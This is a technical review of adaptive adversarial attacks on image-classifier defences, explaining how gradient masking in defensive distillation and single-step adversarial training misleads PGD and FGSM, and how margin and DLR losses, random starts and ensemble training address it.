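# Adaptive attacks on neural network defences that mask gradients or regularize curvature

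## Background: how attacks use the loss surface, and how it can mislead them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the usual case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but gives a different label after an attacker shifts the brightness of its pixels by amounts a person would not notice. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in deep networks since about 2013 and have proposed many defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers had quickly shown that most of these defences did not work.

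Many of these defences act on the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Strong attacks mostly work by following the gradient of the loss uphill, so a defence can stop them by flattening, smoothing or breaking up the loss around each input. Sometimes this removes the adversarial examples, but sometimes it only makes them harder to find, and the model scores well until someone designs an attack for that particular defence. A standard attack fails in both cases, so they look the same at first.

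### The threat model and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as setting out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is usually to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack), and sometimes to cause one chosen wrong label (a targeted attack). The capability is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, called the perturbation radius and written ε. Most work on images measures this change by the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Some papers use Euclidean length, ℓ2, instead. A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack can use only its outputs. Defenders normally have to assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs'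 principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

Real attackers have no reason to keep their perturbations within 8/255. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the setting because it is precise and because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the radius. Nobody can compute it for a network of ordinary size by checking every case. Images in CIFAR-10, the benchmark that most of these defences use, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers each. At radius 8/255 each number can take up to 17 values, so one image has up to about 10^3780 altered versions. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it can miss rare failures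 that an attacker may still find. For example, a system that fails once in a billion random trials has a 99.9% chance of passing a million of them.

Researchers run an attack and count the inputs that survive. A successful attack proves that an input has an adversarial example, but a failed one may only mean that the search was bad. The measured share of robust inputs is therefore an upper bound on the true share, and a better attack can lower it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same point as a distance, since an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change returns one at least as large as the true minimum.

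A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and such proofs are feasible mostly for networks designed to allow them. On one such network, a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the upper and lower bounds are close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, reduced its accuracy to 93.96% at a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%. Most defences have no such proof, and the only evidence for them is that attacks have failed.

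### Climbing the loss: FGSM and PGD

A classifier turns an input x into one raw score per class, the logits z₁ to z_K, and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that the model gives to the correct class y:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The loss is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. If p_y is above one half, no other class can be more probable, so a misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69. With only two classes, every input with a loss above log 2 is misclassified.

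Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The attack therefore needs the input gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how fast it rises. Computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as a straight slope. If g is the input gradient and δ the change to the input, the loss rises by roughly the sum of all the products g_i δ_i. Each product is largest when δ_i has the sign of g_i and the full size ε. The attack is then a single step:

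$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. Small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across every pixel value. If each of the 3,072 entries of g has size 0.05, the predicted rise at radius 8/255 is about 4.8, and misclassification is possible once the loss reaches 0.69. Random noise of the same size typically changes the loss by about 0.09, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. In the 2014 experiments, FGSM with a radius of 0.25 made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

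Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which clips every pixel value to within ε of the original and into the valid brightness range. The attack climbs the loss, but its name includes "descent" because this is the same as descending the negative of the loss. The usual version runs the search from several random points within the radius and counts an input as broken if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing images, used typical settings of 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius, and three random starts.

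Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main argument for trusting PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places but at very similar loss values, with no outliers far above the rest. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their evidence came from networks with ordinary or adversarial training, so it might not carry over to a defence that deliberately reshapes the loss.

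### Curvature

FGSM relies on one straight-line approximation of the loss and PGD on a chain of short ones. How good they are depends on curvature, meaning how fast the input gradient changes near the input. The second-order Taylor expansion adds it to the slope:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 3,072 × 3,072, with over nine million entries, so in practice people compute its effect along a few directions instead of the full matrix. The curvature along a unit vector u is uᵀHu. After a move δ, the gradient changes from g to roughly g + Hδ. The gradient at the original input therefore remains a fair guide across the whole allowed region if H is small, but can become inaccurate after a tiny move if H is large.

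A one-dimensional example shows how curvature can mislead a gradient step. Suppose a step of length s changes the loss by gs − ½cs², where g is the initial slope and c is the downward curvature, both positive. A full step of length ε raises the loss only if c is less than 2g/ε. With g = 1 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 20. If c = 50, the loss peaks after a step of 0.02, and after the full step of 0.1 it is 0.15 lower than at the start, so following the gradient has made the model more confident in the right answer.

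The gradient g and the Hessian H describe the loss at one point, and a network can be smooth there but steep a little further out. When both are small, the expansion can therefore be wrong in predicting that the loss cannot rise much and that a gradient attack will find whatever rise there is. This is easy to see in networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, input). Their logits are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and all the bending happens at kinks. Measuring how the gradient changes over a small finite step detects only the kinks that the step crosses.

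### Three misleading shapes

The first example is a flat loss in a model with one input number and two classes. Near the input x = 0, the loss is max(0, 50(x − 0.05)), and the attacker may change x by up to 0.1. The model misclassifies the input when the loss exceeds 0.69, which happens above about x = 0.064. So x = 0.07, where the loss is 1, is an adversarial example well within the attacker's limit.

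At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so PGD started there never moves. The Hessian is also zero, so an attack that used second derivatives would do no better. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes a way to escape saddle points, where the gradient also vanishes, by pushing the input along the direction of greatest upward curvature, but this doesn't work on a plateau because no direction there curves upward.

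A random start does help. The allowed range runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and the slope occupies the part above 0.05, so a uniformly random start lands on the slope with probability 1/4, and from there PGD climbs straight to an error. The chance that at least one of ten starts succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, about 94%. On a test set made up entirely of such inputs, the attacks would give these average scores:

| Attack | Measured robust accuracy |
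|---|---|
| PGD from the original input | 100% |
| PGD, one random start | 75% |
| PGD, three random starts | 42% |
| PGD, ten random starts | 6% |
| True value | 0% |

Random restarts work better in a one-dimensional example than they would on an image with many pixels. If the loss stayed flat unless ten pixel values each fell in the top quarter of their range, a random start would succeed about once in a million tries.

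Cross-entropy produces such plateaus even when no one designs them. When the model gives the correct class nearly all the probability, the gradient shrinks along with the probability left for the wrong classes. With only two classes, a logit gap of 20 leaves the wrong class a probability of about two billionths. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient had been rounded to zero.

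A sharply curved loss surface misleads attacks differently, because the gradient is present and can be large but leads to the wrong place. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found sharp curvature close to the data points in networks trained against one-step attacks, and overcame it by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient for several kinds of network. The loss rises fast and stays high in an undefended network, rises only a little in a robust one, and rises sharply next to the data point before dropping again in one with misleading gradients. A rugged surface has many such bumps, so PGD can stop on a low peak when much higher ones lie within the radius. More steps from the same start may not help, but a different step size or more starts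 often will.

The loss can also jump. Suppose a defence rounds the input before classifying it, so that the loss is 0.1 up to x = 0.06 and 2 beyond. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at it, so gradient ascent cannot cross it. A loss with jumps can also slope between them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a network whose units switch on and off abruptly with small changes to the input. The network has a gradient at nearly every point, but the slope of one small piece of the surface does not indicate how the loss behaves on the next.

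### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A model's gradients are masked when adversarial examples exist but following the gradients does not lead to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" and showed a way around it. The attacker queries the defended model, trains a substitute to imitate it, and makes adversarial examples on the substitute, whose gradients are intact. Many of these examples also fool the original model. For one network trained on FGSM examples with a radius of 0.15, a direct FGSM attack with a radius of 0.3 succeeded on 10% of inputs, while examples made on the substitute succeeded on 39%.

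Gomes illustrates the difference between real robustness and gradient masking with a point, an arrow and a boundary between two classes. Real robustness moves the boundary away from the point, while masking only turns the arrow. Masking can be an accident of training or a direct result of the defence's design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for the second case.

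In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses full knowledge of the defence to target its particular mechanism. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who reads the code sees that the flat part comes from the max(0, ·). The attacker can drop it from the function that PGD maximizes, without changing the model. This leaves 50(x − 0.05), which has a slope of 50 everywhere, so PGD succeeds from x = 0 on the first attempt with no random starts.

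Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included adaptive tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had gone through such tests, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. They attributed this to defenders often reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

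### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for each model takes time and skill, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for anyone to run without tuning. It is a fixed suite of four attacks, and an input counts as broken if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The step size starts at twice the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other climbs a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled, and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The other two attacks, FAB (fast adaptive boundary) and Square Attack, are older. FAB uses a linear approximation of the boundary to look for the smallest change that crosses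 into another class. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack's mixture of attacks matters because each one fails badly on some models. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the other version. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of 49 models without random components, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

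AutoAttack became the standard test, and RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust models, relies on it. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one. Scionis and colleagues add that it cannot check how close it came to the worst case, so a high score can mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were poorly suited to it. The attacks are also fixed in advance, so they are not adapted to the defence being tested.

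### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, is training on adversarial examples that the procedure generates as it goes. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner problem is the attack, which looks for the worst change δ to each training input. The outer problem is ordinary training of the weights θ on the changed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM for the inner problem and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the model could still be vulnerable to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Croce and Hein, who list the published figure as 47.04%, measured 44.04% with AutoAttack, a small drop compared with those of many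 other defences. Athalye and colleagues also tested the method and found no sign of obfuscated gradients.

Every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The model also classified only 87% of unaltered images correctly, where an ordinary network of the period reached about 95%. Even so, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) credits the strongest widely adopted results to adversarial training and to purification, which cleans the input with a generative model before classifying it. Much of the appeal of penalizing the loss surface's slope or curvature directly is that it might give similar robustness without running an attack inside every training step.

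## Defensive distillation: a flat loss from saturated outputs

Defensive distillation is an early defence that needs no adversarial examples during training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and reported that it cut one attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled distilled networks on every image they tried in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The defence had flattened the loss by pushing softmax outputs close to 0 or 1, but the network was almost as easy to fool as before.

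### Training with a temperature

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. Engineers train a large network, record the probabilities it gives to every class, and train a smaller network to reproduce them. The softmax in this procedure has a temperature T, which divides every logit:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures even out the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 10 and 0, the leading class gets 99.995% at T = 1 but only 52.5% at T = 100. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and has four steps:

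1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on every training image at that temperature and record the probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Reset the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues argued that this makes the model smoother. A soft label might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, so the second network does not have to learn full confidence about an ambiguous image. They also derived how the probabilities respond to a change in one pixel value x_j, which in simplified form is:

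$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T} \left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

For given logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the trained weights to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature was reset to T = 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

Their main test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels chosen for their effect on the network's outputs. For each of 100 images, the attack tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 pixel values. On MNIST it succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed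 by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

The original paper did not include an adaptive attack. It argued that the existing attacks were close to optimal for any model, and that an attacker who knew about the distillation had no clear way to exploit it.

### Why the gradient vanished

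The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each wrong class i contributes to the gradient the direction that closes the gap between its logit and the correct one, weighted by its probability p_i. When the model is nearly certain of the correct class, these weights are close to zero, and so is the gradient, even if the logits change steeply.

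Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 15, so the wrong class has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every logit ten times larger but keeps their order, so the scaled model makes the same decision on every input and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the gap grows to 150, and the wrong class's probability falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format that most neural network software uses is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, and FGSM and PGD do not move because they step according to its sign.

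The gradient's direction can become wrong before the gradient disappears. Software typically computes the weight on ∇z_y as p_y − 1. Once the logit gap passes about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1, so the attack loses the term that lowers the correct class's logit and keeps only the term that raises the wrong class's. The remaining term becomes zero at a gap between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles the smallest numbers. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify both rounding and underflow, where a number is too small to store, as reasons cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness.

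Defensive distillation enlarges the logits in this way. During training the softmax receives z/T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to fit its labels. When T is reset to 1, the softmax receives these enlarged logits undivided. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. This growth also undermines the smoothness argument, which depends on the logits staying fixed. If the logits become T times larger, their slopes grow by the same factor, which cancels the 1/T.

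There were already signs of this in the original measurements. At T = 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undefended network. Papernot and colleagues interpreted this as smoothness, but they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸. Their figures also imply that the CIFAR-10 model distilled at T = 20 had an average confidence of 99.6% on the images it classified correctly, up from roughly 89% at T = 1.

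### Attacking the logits

The simplest way to recover useful gradients is to divide the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax when computing them, leaving the classifier unchanged. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. With two other small changes to JSMA, they reached a chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for the distilled one.

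The original JSMA uses the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it also failed on distilled networks because it treats all logits as equally important. Raising the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 counts as much as an equal change in the leading class's logit, although only the second affects the output. Larger logits make this problem worse. FGSM still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

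Their stronger attack drops the softmax altogether. It looks for the smallest change δ that moves the input into a target class t:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The function f, often called the margin loss, is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Its gradient is a difference of logit gradients that isn't multiplied by a probability, so high confidence cannot shrink it. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and reaching the target class, and the attack finds it by repeated search. With κ = 0, the attack stops increasing the target's logit relative to the others once it matches the highest of them, while a larger κ makes the attack continue until the target has a clear lead. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes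 each as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimizes w, which can take any value. This avoids the flat regions that clipping can create.

Carlini and Wagner had a good reason to expect the logits to be a better guide. On the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. They also built versions of the attack for the ℓ∞ distance and for the number of changed pixels. All three succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. The average sizes of the changes, for randomly chosen target classes and pixel values between 0 and 1, were:

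| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ distance | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation had some effect, most visibly on CIFAR-10, where the distances nearly doubled. But an ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, still inside the usual radius of 8/255, and these were targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. Raising the temperature seems to have added no robustness. In a repeat of the MNIST experiment at temperatures from 1 to 100, JSMA's success fell rapidly as before, but the average distance found by the new ℓ2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

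In a separate test, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, raising κ so that the network misclassified them confidently, and then tested them on a second network. At κ = 20, nearly all of the examples fooled a second ordinary network. At κ = 40, all of them fooled a distilled one.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that the defence could be evaded and attributed this partly to gradient masking. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for suspicious inputs. It trains the second network to use that class when the first network's logits vary a lot as random units are switched off. On MNIST, white-box attacks and attacks transferred from other networks did about equally well against it, which suggests less masking. The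 defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 98.41% to 97.28%. Papernot and McDaniel described the evaluation as preliminary.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The untargeted margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which one of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack uses in a targeted form, to remove this dependence:

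$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and z₍₃₎ the third highest. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes both by the same factor. For example, logits of 15, 0 and −5 with the first class correct give −15/20 = −0.75. Multiplying those logits by ten gives −150/200, which is also −0.75. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive for a misclassified one. The denominator also steers the attack towards points where the top two classes are close together and the third is far behind, and so towards a change of label.

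Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem of scale on the CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, which Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 and whose gradient had almost entirely rounded to zero. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss at a radius of 0.031, first on the original model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. PGD achieved very little on the original model. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack far more effective, even though it changes none of the model's decisions.

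The model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, a white-box attack, only reduced accuracy to 79.67%, while the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 47.99% and the full suite to 40.22%. The masking had not misled the model's creators, who had reported 43.17%, close to the full suite's result. The model was therefore moderately robust, and the masking affected only those who relied on cross-entropy. High confidence later hid part of the weakness of another defence, SOAR, which has its own section below.

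Other attacks avoid the problem by using differences of logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that shifting or rescaling the logits does not change FAB's result. In tests on models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better, so DLR's advantage is mainly that it avoids bad failures.

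### Zero gradients in ballot readers

Undefended models can also have this problem. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot. They were concerned that a malicious printer could produce bubbles that look empty but register as votes. They used common architectures, not models from real vote-counting machines.

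The task is easy when every bubble is either blank or fully marked, and the networks became extremely confident. The researchers ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. The gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 for a ResNet-20, a small image network trained on only these two kinds of bubble.

They traced the cause by hand on two similar-looking marks. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the software returned zero, which made the whole gradient zero. The other had a gap of 36.6, which left a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a usable gradient. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is enough to cause these zeros, though some graphics processors use a faster, less precise number format that can make them more common.

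DLR could not fix this unmodified, because two classes have no third-highest logit. Using the second-highest in the denominator instead would give −1 for every correctly classified input, so the loss would still be flat. A two-class loss that ignores shifts in the logits can depend only on the gap between them. If it also ignores scaling, it can depend only on the sign of that gap, which shows only whether the classification is correct and gives no useful gradient. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator, which is the untargeted margin loss. It depends on scale, but it does not flatten as the model becomes more confident.

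They then ran AutoAttack's version of PGD with each loss. These are the robust accuracies of ResNet-20 when trained on clear bubbles only, and when trained on a larger set that included borderline marks:

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Modified DLR | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
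| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a radius of 255/255 the attacker can replace the entire image, so the true figure must be zero and the 100% measured with cross-entropy must be wrong. The rise from 16.8% to 64.7% can't be real either, since a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does. The first model may still be robust to small changes, since the attack with the modified loss also failed at 4/255. Training on borderline marks removed that robustness, but a real ballot reader has to handle such marks.

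Another solution keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before each gradient step. Yu and colleagues divide all the logits by the gap between the top two and multiply them by a chosen constant. They treat the gap as a fixed number when they take the gradient, since letting it vary would make the loss flat with two classes. With a constant of 1, the wrong class in a two-class model has a probability of about 27% as long as the model is correct, so its weight in the gradient cannot vanish. An earlier version of the method used 1 because it worked well in experiments. Yu and colleagues instead derive the constant from an analysis of the rounding error, and report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

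## Single-step adversarial training: a loss surface that bends away from the attack

Defensive distillation makes the gradient too small for attacks to follow. Training a network on FGSM examples can fail in a different way. The gradient stays large but leads to an input the network still classifies correctly, while adversarial examples exist elsewhere within the perturbation radius. This failure is unintentional and can go unnoticed until someone attacks the network with more than one step.

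FGSM training is attractive because it is cheap. Each weight update needs one forward and backward pass to build the adversarial example and another to train on it, about twice the cost of ordinary training, compared with about eleven times for ten-step PGD training. The objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\right)\right]$$

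The weights θ determine both which altered input FGSM produces and how the network classifies it. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 work on ensemble adversarial training that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore make this objective small in two ways. The loss can be low everywhere within the radius, which is what the designer wants, or it can be low at the point FGSM reaches and high elsewhere, which they call a degenerate minimum.

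The one-dimensional example in the background section shows how curvature allows this. The full FGSM step passes over the peak of the loss, and training on the point where the step lands would treat the input as safe.

### A sharp bend in ImageNet networks

Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely, with a radius of up to 16/256. These are the error rates at that radius, with an ordinary Inception v3 for comparison:

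| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on an undefended Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Against the one-step attack, the trained network seems almost fully protected. But the same attack did more damage to it when computed on a different network, even though an attacker with the model's own gradients should do better. Examples made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. Inception v4's error rate was 31.1% on these examples, compared with 39.2% on examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, not just made the network more resistant to it.

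Plots of the loss showed that the cause was a sharp bend right next to the images. A single step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average length was 0.17 on the adversarially trained network and 0.10 on the ordinary one, so the gradient had not vanished.

The attack in the table's last row, which they called R+FGSM in its basic form, first moves away from the sharply curved area:

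$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0,I)), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x',y))$$

The random step moves every pixel value up or down by α, here half the radius, and the gradient step uses the rest. This attack computes only one gradient, yet it caused more errors in the trained network than two gradient steps did. A random first step therefore worked better than a first step along the gradient at the original image.

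Training on the new attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Training on examples from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training remedies this by taking some of the adversarial examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. These examples often also fool the network being trained, which cannot weaken them by bending its own loss surface. Half of the images in each batch are adversarial, and their source switches at random between the current network and the fixed ones. The gradients used to make examples on the fixed networks can be computed in advance.

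Tramèr and colleagues tested ensemble training with attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in training. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate under these attacks was 44.4% without a defence, 34.5% after ordinary single-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. Error on unaltered images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. The loss surface also bent less sharply. A single step reached 14% of the loss that an iterative attack found, up from 8% after ordinary single-step training.

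Iterative and random-step white-box attacks still produced error rates about as high as for networks trained in the ordinary single-step way. Ensemble training was therefore a defence against transferred examples, and it later did well in a 2017 competition in which attackers submitted altered images without querying the defences. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 model came first of 70 entries in the opening round. After its creators released it, most of the top final entries built on it. The overall winner, which cleaned images before classifying them, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% on some attacks. An entry that randomly altered images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including some computed on the released model.

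### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to attacking the network in training, but with a different random start and a longer gradient step than R+FGSM. They drew each pixel's starting offset uniformly from −ε to ε, took an FGSM step of size α from there, and clipped the result to the radius. In a comparison on MNIST, training with R+FGSM gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58%, the new start alone gave 72.92%, and both changes together gave 86.21%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these versions gave the following results against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

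| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The successful FGSM versions trained in about 12 minutes and the PGD version in 69. Wong and colleagues said their method was as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the PGD figures published earlier, but their own PGD model did better. FGSM training can still produce real robustness. On two small MNIST networks, exact verification at a radius of 0.1 proved 96.8% of inputs robust after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

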